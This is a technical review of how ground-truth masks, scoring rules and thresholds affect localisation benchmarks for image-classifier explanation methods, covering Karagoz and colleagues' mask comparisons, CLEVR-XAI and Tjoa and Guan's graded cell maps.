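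The last metric is the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are. In the hard form, the tester finds the distance from every pixel of each shape to the nearest pixel of the other shape and keeps the largest. The soft form that Karagoz and colleagues introduce is an average,

soft distance = (1 ÷ K) × sum over mask pixels g and map pixels i of A(i) × d(g, i),

where d(g, i) is the distance between the two pixels. They describe it as a measure of how well the relevance covers the mask, but it doesn't reward coverage. For a map with a fixed total, the formula gives the lowest distance when all the relevance sits on one central spot. Suppose the mask is a circular outline with a radius of 10 pixels. A single dot in the middle, which lies outside the mask, has a soft distance of 10, while a map spread evenly along the outline has a distance of about 12.7. The soft distance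 therefore works against edge-tracing maps even when the ground truth is an edge.

Karagoz and colleagues combine the four metrics by converting each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and taking the mean. For each mask, the published means of the four methods add up to zero, so they measure how a method does relative to the other three. A method's "best" mask is therefore the one on which it compares best with the others. On the 2D shapes, for instance, the best mask for plain gradients is the point, but they come last of the four methods on that mask too.

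### What changes with the mask and the scoring

For each method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four masks twice, once with soft scoring and once with hard scoring after keeping only the top 10% of pixels. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.67 on the 2D shapes, 0.42 on both the 3D shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 on the chest scans. The best mask changed for one of the four methods on the 2D shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the 3D shapes and three on the chest scans.

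Some of these changes are tiny. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's best mask under hard scoring was the region, with 1.212, followed by the box, with 1.206. The negative figure for the chest scans comes mainly from Guided Grad-CAM, whose ranking reversed completely. The other three methods average 0.11. When Karagoz and colleagues resampled the annotated chest scans, the 95% intervals for Grad-CAM's top two masks under soft scoring overlapped almost entirely, at −0.88 to −0.13 for the box and −0.86 to −0.02 for the point. The chest results are good evidence that soft and hard rankings disagree on those scans, but not that they tend to be opposites.

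A ranking of masks is less useful to someone who wants to choose an explanation method. The same published scores also give the method with the highest average on each mask:

| Data | Scoring | Region | Outline | Box | Point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| 2D shapes | Hard | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
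| 3D shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| 3D shapes | Hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | Soft | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | Plain gradients |
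| Chest scans | Hard | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |

Switching from soft to hard scoring changes which method ranks first in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and mask. On the brain scans, the top method depends on the scoring but not on the mask. One plausible reason is that Grad-CAM's smooth maps spread weak relevance well beyond a tumour, and the cut in hard scoring removes this relevance. Integrated Gradients changes rank the most, from first with soft scoring to last with hard scoring on the outlines of the 3D shapes.

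The effect of edges is clearest on the 2D shapes. With soft scoring, Guided Grad-CAM averages 0.93 on the outline and 0.02 on the region. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs, averages −0.69 on the outline and 0.13 on the region. On the brain scans the difference is much smaller, and Guided Grad-CAM leads on both regions and outlines.

Karagoz and colleagues' combined rankings only loosely support their conclusion that region-focused methods align with region-based ground truths when the metric measures overlap. Grad-CAM is their main example of a region-focused method, but the region is its best mask in only one of the eight rankings, a near tie on the brain scans. The box or the point comes first in the other seven.

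### How the cut affects each mask

The hard scores above all use the top 10% of pixels. Across the ten cutoffs that Karagoz and colleagues tried, mass accuracy was about as steady as IoU. Both were less steady than the pointing game but steadier than the Hausdorff distance, which was the least steady metric. The Hausdorff distance may have rated low partly because of its units. They rated all the metrics on one scale, by how widely the values spread, and a distance in pixels can vary far more than a score between 0 and 1.

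The steadiness of IoU also depends on the mask. The point received the highest steadiness rating with all four methods on all four datasets, while regions and outlines mostly rated medium and boxes often rated low. The point's score is steady because it is always close to zero, not because the point is a more reliable ground truth. The disk has 13 pixels, and the top 1% of a 224 × 224 image is already 502 pixels, so the IoU can't exceed 0.026 at that cut or 0.003 at the top 10%. A box is larger, so its IoU can vary more.

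Karagoz and colleagues also looked for a plateau, a range of cuts over which a score hardly changes. They measured it back from the loosest cut, which keeps every pixel and so gives every method the same IoU, K ÷ N. A plateau that reaches this cut therefore shows where the explanation no longer matters, rather than where it is safe to cut. For IoU on the 2D shapes, no plateau begins before the top 30% of pixels, and most begin at the top 90%.

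The cut can also decide a comparison between methods. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heat maps into boxes and compared them with 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. For class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, raising the cut from 50% to 75% of the map's range shrank the typical box from 5.9 to 1.45 times the size of the radiologist's box. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%.

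After the cut, a map often consists of several separate pieces, and the tester has to decide which to draw the box around. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map by a second map that shows how unusual each patch is compared with the same place in other people's X-rays. With a box around the largest piece, 64% of PACE's boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, the best result of the three methods tested. That fell to 42% with a box around the piece containing the strongest pixel and 44% with a box around all the pieces, both the worst results of the three. The same choices changed the results for class activation mapping and Grad-CAM by at most about two percentage points.

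### Matching the metric to the map

Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the metric to the explanation's behaviour, with overlap metrics and region masks for region-focused maps, and the pointing game or mass accuracy for edge-focused or diffuse maps. They also advise testers to use several metrics, report both soft and hard scores, and show how results vary with the threshold.

When testers use the matching rule to compare methods, a method's rank can depend on how they classify it. With soft scoring on the regions of the 2D shapes, Guided Grad-CAM comes third of four. If a tester decides that it is an edge-focused method and scores it on outlines, it comes first.

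*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes how a tester could rig an evaluation by choosing, from the settings that researchers generally accept, the one that maximises the favoured method's score minus the sum of the other methods' scores. The paper demonstrates the problem on faithfulness tests, which hide pixels and measure how the classifier's output changes. On images of handwritten digits, LRP was the worst of three methods when noise replaced the hidden pixels and the best when they were blurred.

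Choosing each method's best mask from the rankings of Karagoz and colleagues is the same calculation. The four methods' z-scores for a mask add up to zero, so if one method scores z, the other three add up to −z, and the difference is z − (−z) = 2z. The mask where a method's z is highest is therefore the one a tester would choose to rig the comparison in that method's favour. Karagoz and colleagues use the rankings legitimately, to study which masks suit which maps, but a benchmark that gave each method its own best mask would be comparing their most favourable scores.

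Localisation metrics check whether an explanation falls inside a region of interest. Wickstrøm and colleagues consider them harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. That is true only if the mask is fixed in advance. A tester who can choose among four masks, two forms of scoring and ten cuts could pick the combination that gives the result they want.

Another weak point is how Karagoz and colleagues identify edge-focused maps. They keep the strongest 10% of pixels and compute the share of their relevance that lies on the rim of the area they form. That rim need not follow the object's edge. In a map of isolated specks, every speck is all rim, so the map has the highest possible share even if no speck is near the object's edge. A high share is therefore no evidence that an outline is the right ground truth.

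A method can score well on outlines even if its heat maps barely depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heat maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that this reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision.

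A better reason to use an outline is that the task depends on edges. A classifier that tells circles from squares probably relies on curves and corners, since the middle of a plain circle looks much like the middle of a plain square. An outline would then be a sensible ground truth for all four methods, including Grad-CAM, which does badly on it. The tester can choose the outline before seeing any heat maps.

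If the task doesn't determine which option to use, averaging over all of them removes the temptation to pick one. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking methods across many settings for this reason. Applying their idea to the four masks and two forms of scoring gives average ranks on the 2D shapes of 1.4 for Integrated Gradients, 2.3 for Grad-CAM, 2.4 for Guided Grad-CAM and 4.0 for plain gradients. On the 3D shapes, Grad-CAM leads with 1.5.

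Whichever of these is used, agreement with a mask is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Karagoz and colleagues caution that a high alignment score does not establish faithfulness. Qiu tested faithfulness separately by covering small patches of each X-ray one at a time, recording how much the classifier's score changed, and correlating these changes with the heat maps. On the network where PACE best overlapped the radiologists' boxes under the usual box rule, it had the lowest correlation, at 0.15, against 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.22 for class activation mapping. Half of PACE's map comes from a separate network that plays no part in the classifier's decision. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the diseased area, and the class activation map for understanding why the classifier made its prediction.

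## CLEVR-XAI and the choice of which objects count

A tester can mark an object with a region, an outline, a box or a point, but when a picture contains several objects, the tester first has to decide which of them count. In the benchmark CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues do this by asking the network a question about the picture. The question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" makes the sphere relevant, while a question about the cube beside it makes the cube relevant in the same picture.

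### The scenes, the questions and the network

CLEVR is a collection of computer-rendered scenes with questions that test visual reasoning. Arras and colleagues used its software to generate 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects at random places on a grey surface. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours, two sizes and two materials, shiny metal or dull rubber. Objects often stand close together or partly hide one another. Arras and colleagues got exact outlines without annotators by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object.

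The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about the shape, colour, size or material of one object, and 100,000 complex questions that can also involve positions, comparisons, counting and the logical operators "and" and "or". The grey surface looks the same in every scene, so it can't reveal an answer. Arras and colleagues infer that a correct heat map should put very little relevance there. This assumes that an uninformative background doesn't help the network indirectly.

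CLEVR-XAI tests explanations of a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers reduce a 128×128 image to a 7×7 grid, and a separate part turns the question into a list of numbers. The network then combines every pair of grid cells with the question, processes each pair in the same way, adds up the results and picks one of 28 answers. It got 98.2% of the simple questions right and 93.3% of the complex ones.

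### Five masks from one program

Every question comes with a program, a sequence of steps that computes the answer from the software's record of the scene. Many of the steps return a set of objects, and the masks are built from these sets:

- **Single Object** marks the one object that a simple question asks about.
- **Unique** marks every object that the program singles out because the question refers to exactly one such thing, as in "the grey cube".
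- **Unique First-non-empty** adds one more set to Unique. The tester goes through the program backwards from the answer and takes the first set that contains any objects.
- **Union** marks every object that any step returns, apart from the opening step, which returns the whole scene.
- **All Objects** marks everything except the background, whatever the question.

Single Object exists only for simple questions and All Objects for both kinds. The other three are for complex questions, such as "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?" In an example scene from Arras and colleagues, a program for this question runs as follows:

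1. Take all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the shiny ones, which include a small brown sphere and a large purple cylinder.
3. Keep the spheres among those, which leaves the small brown sphere.
4. Confirm that exactly one object is left.
5. Find the other objects of the same size: a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small.
6. Answer "yes", because step 5 found something.

Unique contains only the brown sphere, which step 4 returned. For Unique First-non-empty, the backward search skips step 6, which returns a word, and stops at step 5, so the mask holds all four small objects. Union also includes the large purple cylinder, because step 2 returned it. All Objects adds every other object in the scene.

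The large cylinder is in the Union mask only because the program filters by material before shape. Filtering by shape first would give the same answer, but step 2 would then return all the spheres. The mask would lose the cylinder and gain any rubber spheres, even though the picture and the question were the same.

About 10% of complex questions have no Unique mask, because their programs never single out one object. In one example, the program follows two branches, one starting from the large objects and the other from the green ones, and only a large purple cube remains at the end. Unique First-non-empty marks only that cube, while Union also marks a second large cube and a small green cylinder that the program included at first and later dropped.

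The masks differ greatly in size. The last column below is also the chance level for mass accuracy and rank accuracy.

| Mask | Mean number of objects | Mean number of pixels | Share of the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single Object | 1.0 | 428 | 2.6% |
| Unique | 2.0 | 837 | 5.1% |
| Unique First-non-empty | 2.5 | 1,042 | 6.4% |
| Union | 4.8 | 1,958 | 12.0% |
| All Objects (complex questions) | 6.5 | 2,650 | 16.2% |

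### How the mask moves the scores

Arras and colleagues scored only questions that the network had answered correctly. Among the complex ones they also left out counting, at which the network was weaker, and questions about whether something exists when the answer is "no", since no object in the scene then matches. These are the mean scores for three of the methods:

| Questions | Mask | LRP, mass | Integrated Gradients, mass | LRP, rank | Integrated Gradients, rank | SmoothGrad, rank |
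| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Single Object | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Simple | All Objects | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Complex | Unique | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Complex | Unique First-non-empty | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Complex | Union | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Complex | All Objects | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

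On simple questions, LRP scores 0.14 higher than Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy with the Single Object mask and 0.01 lower with All Objects. Subtracting the Single Object score from the All Objects score gives the share of relevance that fell on other objects. Integrated Gradients put 71% of its relevance on the target, 26% on other objects and 3% on the background, while LRP put 85%, 11% and 4%. The two methods avoid the background about equally well and differ almost entirely in how much relevance they give to objects the question is not about.

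LRP's lead also shrinks on complex questions, from 0.15 with Unique to 0.04 with Union, and then disappears. The largest single change is from Unique First-non-empty to Union, which raises Integrated Gradients' score by 0.17 and LRP's by 0.07. Union adds mostly objects that the program selected and then discarded, so Integrated Gradients evidently assigns these objects a good deal of relevance.

### Enlarging a mask

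Mass accuracy can't fall when a mask grows. Let G be the original mask and G′ a larger one that contains all of G. The relevance inside G′ is the relevance inside G plus the relevance on the added pixels. The map's total doesn't depend on the mask, so

mass accuracy on G′ = mass accuracy on G + (relevance on the added pixels ÷ total relevance).

Arras and colleagues pool their maps so that no pixel is negative, which means the last term is zero or more. A high mass accuracy therefore doesn't justify a generous mask, because adding pixels to a mask never lowers the score. They also shrank the masks from 320×480 pixels to 128×128 and kept every pixel the object touched, which widens the masks slightly and so can raise the scores but not lower them.

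Rank accuracy behaves differently because the mask's size also sets how many pixels the tester takes from the map. Suppose the target has 4 pixels and they are the 4 strongest in the map, so rank accuracy is 1. Adding other objects enlarges the mask to 12 pixels, so the tester now takes the 12 strongest. If the next 8 all lie on the background, rank accuracy drops to 4/12, or 0.33. Because the original hits still count, when the mask grows from K to K′ pixels, the new score is at least the old one multiplied by K ÷ K′.

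SmoothGrad's rank accuracy on simple questions, for example, falls from 0.49 to 0.34 with the larger mask. Its strongest pixels are often on the target, but the next strongest are often on the background rather than on other objects. Rank accuracy also falls for VarGrad, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, so the larger mask lowers it for 4 of the 11 methods in the results.

Arras and colleagues use All Objects as a weak sanity check of whether relevance stays off the background. This works for mass accuracy but not for rank accuracy, which gives selective maps low scores. A map that marked the whole target and nothing else would score 1.0 in mass accuracy on All Objects, but with masks of average size and ties broken at random, its rank accuracy would be only about 0.28.

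### Small objects and coarse maps

Grad-CAM came last on simple questions with the Single Object mask, with a mass accuracy of 0.09, partly because of the size of the objects. Its map starts as a 7×7 grid, so each cell covers about 330 pixels of the 128×128 image, while the average small target has 189 pixels. Even if all the relevance were in the correct cell, much of it would fall outside the object.

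For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's mass accuracy rises to 0.29. The chance level also rises, from 2.6% to at least 6.1%, so the improvement relative to chance is much smaller than the improvement in raw score. Median rank accuracy increases more, from 0.01 on all targets to 0.58 on the large ones. Grad-CAM therefore usually highlights the right place when the target is large but spreads its relevance far beyond it, and its strongest pixels usually miss small targets altogether.

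This weakness matters to anyone who needs to explain decisions about small objects. The result is much less informative about how Grad-CAM would do on photographs with one large subject, where its maps scored well in the pointing game.

### Pooling rules and tuning

Arras and colleagues let each method use its best pooling rule. For rank accuracy, the best rule for every method that needed pooling was to take the largest absolute value across the colour channels. For mass accuracy, the squared rules did best.

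Squaring can raise mass accuracy a lot without moving any relevance between pixels. In a one-channel map with 10 target pixels of value 3 and 90 background pixels of value 1, mass accuracy is 30/120, or 0.25. After squaring, it is 90/180, or 0.50. The best version of plain gradients squared the gradient and then applied a squared pooling, which amounts to a fourth power. In this example, that raises the score to 810/900, or 0.90. The published 0.49 for plain gradients therefore comes from a much sharper map than a user would get by plotting the gradients themselves.

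Grad-CAM needs no pooling, so its map was not sharpened in this way, and its mass accuracy of 0.09 is not quite comparable with the other figures. But pooling alone doesn't explain why Grad-CAM came last, because it also came last in rank accuracy on these questions, and squaring a one-channel map doesn't change the order of its pixels.

Besides the pooling rule, Arras and colleagues also tuned each method's settings. They kept the settings with the highest score on the Single Object mask and reported that same score. For SmoothGrad, they considered four variants, five noise levels and four sample sizes, which with ten pooling rules makes up to 800 combinations. With noise and sample sizes in the range its inventors suggested, SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower, little better than that of plain gradients.

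The settings were chosen using the ground-truth masks, which someone explaining a real classifier would not have, as Arras and colleagues acknowledge. Machine-learning researchers also normally tune on one set of data and report results on another, to avoid rewarding lucky settings, but that is a smaller problem here because an average over roughly 39,000 questions hardly varies by chance. Arras and colleagues kept the settings fixed for the complex questions, which makes those a somewhat better test, although the scenes and the network were the same. LRP still scored 0.82 on them with the Unique mask.

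Wojciech Samek, one of the benchmark's creators, also helped develop LRP. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement of the work by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Samek said the team was "extremely happy" that LRP had come out among the best. The results for Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to LRP with one simple rule in every layer, are somewhat reassuring. It reached a mass accuracy of 0.80 on simple questions, still well ahead of Integrated Gradients, so LRP's lead doesn't depend on an elaborate choice of rules. The choice does matter, though, because another standard LRP rule performed very poorly when applied throughout the network.

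### Does the network use only the target?

The Single Object mask assumes that the network uses the target object to answer the question. This assumption is safest for questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object, whereas its shadow might reveal its shape. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning and scoring on colour questions alone. If the network relied heavily on the surroundings for other questions, the scores for colour should have been clearly higher. LRP's score rose only from 0.85 to 0.87, and that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70. The researchers conclude that the network relies mainly on the target object, whatever the question.

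The argument is partly circular, because it uses the heat maps under test to establish where the network looks. The network's mistakes are more independent evidence. In one example, the network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball. All 11 heat maps had a mass accuracy of 0.0 for the ball, and the relevance appeared to be on a small brown cylinder, which would explain the answer. The example also shows why the evaluation left out questions the network answered wrongly, since maps that were probably correct got the worst possible score.

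Their results conflict with the weight-randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that a network with random weights is too far from the real prediction to be a good test. Guided backpropagation does seem to be more than an edge detector here, because it put 72% of its relevance on objects, including 58% on the target. If it had spread the 72% evenly over the objects' area, regardless of the question, the target would have received about 12%. A network with random weights could hardly have singled out the object that the question named. This doesn't refute the earlier test, which used other networks, but it shows that the failure isn't universal.

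Arras and colleagues admit that their masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise shapes. They preferred realistic lighting to a simpler toy world, and argue that crowded, overlapping objects discourage the network from relying on the space around an object. The colour test suggests that shadows matter little on average, but they may still matter for particular questions, such as those about the shape of a half-hidden object.

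Questions that compare objects are a more serious difficulty. In the question about the shiny sphere, the answer is "yes" because another small object exists, yet Unique marks only the sphere. If the network relied equally on the sphere and the cyan cube, a perfectly faithful heat map would score 0.50 on Unique and 1.0 on Unique First-non-empty. The Unique First-non-empty mask would still be too large, because the network needed only one of the three other small objects to answer correctly.

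Simple questions have a milder form of the same problem. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", a network may have to process other spheres and other cyan things to tell the target apart from them. The Relation Network does this by design, since it examines every pair of grid cells, including pairs that contain no part of the target. So the 26% of relevance that Integrated Gradients put on other objects could be an error, or it could correctly show that the network compared those objects with the target and rejected them. If it is correct, LRP scores higher on the selective masks partly because it leaves out objects that the network used.

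Uncertainty is another possible cause. When the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose to 0.90 and Integrated Gradients' to 0.75. Arras and colleagues suggest that an uncertain network spreads its relevance over several objects, and they leave open whether any method could reach 1.0 on the selective masks. But even at that probability, a quarter of the relevance in Integrated Gradients fell outside the target, so uncertainty can't be the main explanation.

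The masks can't show which objects the network relies on, because the program describes one way to solve the task and the network learned only from the answers. A more direct check would be to change or remove one of the other objects, render the scene again and measure how much the network's score changes. Tests that alter the input are usually criticized for producing unnatural images, but CLEVR's software could avoid this problem. Arras and colleagues used only unmodified scenes.

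### Later uses of the benchmark

The method ranking, published in a journal in 2022, comes from a single 12-layer network. It is best read as a historical result, especially since Nishankar and colleagues found in 2026 that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers.

A rerun differs too much from the original experiment to confirm or overturn its result. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, trained ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, on CLEVR-XAI scenes. ResNet-18 takes no question as input, so Katakam replaced the questions with the single task of deciding whether metal or rubber dominates the scene, and kept only scenes where at least 60% of the objects shared a material. The network reached 91.5% accuracy.

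For this task Katakam chose All Objects, reasoning that the network has to use many objects and that a mask of just one would count most of the correct relevance as error. The choice is sensible, and it shows that the right CLEVR-XAI mask depends on the question. All Objects is close to the natural ground truth for a question about the whole scene, but it is only a loose check for a question about one sphere.

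The scores, however, barely differ from chance. A random map had a mass accuracy of 0.154, Integrated Gradients 0.151 and the best method, SmoothGrad, 0.169. Katakam used a black baseline for Integrated Gradients, which had also done badly in the original study, and Grad-CAM's map had shrunk to a 2×2 grid. Katakam reports that one of the new methods beat Integrated Gradients by 37% in IoU, at 0.149 against 0.109, but a random map scored 0.130. The new method's map also averages squared gradients over the training set, so it is identical for every image and can't explain individual decisions, however well it overlaps with the objects.

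Later work has used the metrics more widely than the ranking. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies rank accuracy to 11 vision models and five explanation methods. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It explains why a model predicts one verb form over another, takes the verb's subject as the ground truth, and measures the share of positive relevance that falls on it.

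## A graded map with separate values for object and distinguishing feature

The masks in CLEVR-XAI cover whole objects, and every pixel of a chosen object counts equally. This suits a question about a sphere's colour, which is visible all over the sphere, but it works less well for a classifier whose classes look almost alike, such as a plain round cell and a round cell with a bar across it. Tjoa and Guan drew artificial cells of this kind for *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (released in 2020, published in a journal in 2022). Their ground truth is a graded map that gives the cell one value and the feature that distinguishes its class a higher one.

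### Ten classes and three levels

Three of the ten classes are round cells: one plain, one with a bar and one with a plus sign. Three are rectangular cells that differ in the main colour of their border. Another three are round cells with one, three or eight tails, and the last class is background with no cell. There are three types of background, and random noise distorts the cells.

The program draws each cell part by part, so it can produce the ground truth at the same time. Background pixels get 0, the cell body gets 0.4, and the features that tell the classes apart get 0.9. In a rectangular cell, for example, the border gets 0.9 and the interior 0.4.

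A binary mask would lose one of these distinctions. If it covered the whole cell, a heat map that marked the cell evenly would get a perfect score without picking out the bar. If it covered only the bar, relevance on the rest of the cell would count as just as wrong as relevance in the background.

### Matching bands

The scoring takes four steps:

1. Add up the three colour channels of the heat map.
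2. Divide by the largest absolute value, so that the map lies between −1 and 1.
3. Cut the map into five bands with a lower cut t₁ and an upper cut t₂. Values above t₂ go into band 2, values between t₁ and t₂ into band 1, and values near zero into band 0. Bands −1 and −2 mirror these for negative values.
4. Compare each pixel's band with its true level, which is 2 for a distinguishing feature, 1 for the cell body and 0 for the background.

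A true positive is a cell pixel in exactly the right band. A false negative is a cell pixel in band 0. A false positive is either a background pixel outside band 0 or a cell pixel in the wrong band. Precision is the number of true positives divided by true plus false positives, and recall is the number of true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. (Read literally, the published definition counts a blank cell pixel as both a false positive and a false negative. The example below counts it only as a false negative.)

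Take an image of ten pixels and set the cuts at 0.3 and 0.5:

| Pixels | True level | Heat map values | Bands | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 background | 0 | 0, 0.10, 0, 0.35 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 true negatives, 1 false positive |
| 4 cell body | 1 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.10, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 true positives, 2 false negatives |
| 2 distinguishing | 2 | 1.00, 0.40 | 2, 1 | 1 true positive, 1 false positive |

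Precision and recall are both 3/5. The last distinguishing pixel has a value of 0.40, so the map marks the cell there but ranks the pixel too low. It would be a hit against a binary mask of the cell, but here it is a false positive, like the stray mark on the background.

If the map had left that pixel blank, precision would rise to 3/4 and recall would fall to 3/6. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.60 either way, because for a given number of true positives it depends only on the sum of false positives and false negatives. Band matching therefore gives no partial credit for a value that narrowly misses the correct band.

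Recall can also miss errors. A constant positive map falls entirely in band 2 after scaling, so it has no false negatives and a recall of 1.0, although every body pixel is in the wrong band. The error shows only in the precision, which is 2/10 in this example.

### Moving the cuts

Any fixed pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so Tjoa and Guan test 56 pairs, lowering both thresholds from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.025 and 0.225. For each image, they record the average and best precision and recall across these pairs. The best precision and best recall can come from different pairs.

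The average, unlike the best scores, penalizes even a heat map exactly proportional to the ground truth. Such a map has values of 0, 0.44 and 1 after scaling. In 44 of the 56 settings, the upper cut is below 0.44, so the whole cell body moves into band 2 and becomes a false positive. With four body pixels and two distinguishing ones, the map's precision would average only 0.48.

The same movement between bands explains the study's unusual ROC curves. An ordinary ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as a single threshold changes. A very high threshold marks no pixels, giving the point (0, 0), and a very low one marks every pixel, giving (1, 1). Lowering the threshold can only add marked pixels, so neither rate can fall.

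With bands, lowering the cuts can turn a true positive into a false positive. At the lowest setting in the ten-pixel example, the weak distinguishing pixel becomes a true positive, but the two correct body pixels become false positives. The curve runs from a false positive rate of 0.40 and a recall of 0.60 to a false positive rate of 0.67 and a recall of 0.75, so it reaches neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1). This is partly because the range of cuts is limited, so the strictest setting still marks some pixels and the loosest leaves zero-valued pixels unmarked.

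Tjoa and Guan report that most methods fall in a region of the ROC plot traditionally considered poor. However, the false positives include misplaced cell pixels as well as background, so the plot's diagonal no longer represents random guessing. Methods in that region therefore did not necessarily do worse than chance.

### What eight methods scored

Tjoa and Guan tested explanations of three networks, ResNet34, AlexNet and VGG, which they had fine-tuned on 6,400 images. Average accuracy on 1,600 new images was between 95% and 99%. The eight explanation methods included plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift. DeepLift compares the network's activations on the image with those on a baseline and passes the differences back through the network.

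Recall was generally low. Many maps traced the cell's border, sometimes faintly, and left most of the interior blank. Plain gradients on AlexNet had the highest average recall because they spread a halo of relevance around the cell, which made the placement somewhat less accurate. Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, also had fairly high recall, largely because it covered the images with a grid of artefacts, but its precision was low.

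The researchers added between one and eight convolutional layers to AlexNet and found no trend toward maps that concentrate more on edges. They ran this test because ResNet34, the deepest of the three networks, had produced the sparsest maps, which suggested that depth has this effect.

The blank interiors are weak evidence against the explanation methods. A network can recognise a red-bordered rectangle from its border alone, so a faithful map might leave the interior blank and score lower on recall. Tjoa and Guan partly accept this, saying that users need to know whether locating the object is part of the explanation.

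The images are synthetic, but the value of 0.4 for the body is a human judgement about what an explanation should include, so the score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Lee and colleagues argue that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only alongside a handcrafted model, because different models can fit the same data in different ways.

Tjoa and Guan also trained a small network of their own, mabCAM, with a second output that learns to reproduce the graded maps. Its mean precision and recall both exceeded 0.8, while the other methods barely passed 0.4 in precision at best. This shows that a network can learn the designers' map, much as it could learn to outline any other object. It is no evidence that mabCAM's class predictions depend on those pixels, because the training rewards the same map whatever the classifying part of the network uses. (mabCAM also outputs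 its bands directly, so it avoided the moving cuts.)

### No pixel counts against a class

The scoring has two negative bands, but the ground truth has no negative values. Any pixel in a negative band is therefore a false positive, wherever it lies.

This affected DeepLift in particular, which gave negative values to some of the pixels that the ground truth marks as distinguishing. Tjoa and Guan judged from example maps that DeepLift's recall would be much better if testers took absolute values, but they report no scores computed that way. They add that the maps may be incomprehensible if a negative value means evidence against the class.

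Dropping the signs after summing the channels can't lower either score, so an improvement would be little evidence of what the signs mean. Before this step, a negative pixel is a false positive whether it lies on the background or the cell. Dropping the signs leaves a background pixel as a false positive, while a cell pixel either remains one or becomes a hit.

Evidence against a class can easily arise in these images. mabCAM often confused plain round cells with one-tailed cells, and background noise sometimes resembled a tail. If a network correctly classifies a cell as plain and round despite such noise, a faithful map might give the noise a negative value because it lowered the score for that class. The benchmark would count this as an error. Testing signs properly requires a signed ground truth, which specially built networks can provide.

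### Ordered labels and measured amounts

The values 0.4 and 0.9 only rank the pixels. Nobody measured them, so they don't mean that a pixel of the bar matters 2.25 times as much as a pixel of the body. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) distinguishes two properties of attributions, ordering and proportionality, and labels like these can test only ordering.

Band matching partly accounts for this, because it replaces the true values with levels 0, 1 and 2. But the heat map's values must still be certain sizes to fall on the right side of the cuts. A map with 0.1 on the body and 1.0 on the bar has the right order, yet the body falls into band 0 in 41 of the 56 settings.

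Correlation and squared error use the numbers themselves. The table scores four heat maps against the same ten-pixel ground truth, with the cuts at 0.3 and 0.5:

| Heat map (body, distinguishing feature) | Band precision | Band recall | Correlation | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to the truth (0.44, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Weak body (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
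| Feature only (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.066 |
| Whole cell evenly (1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.146 |

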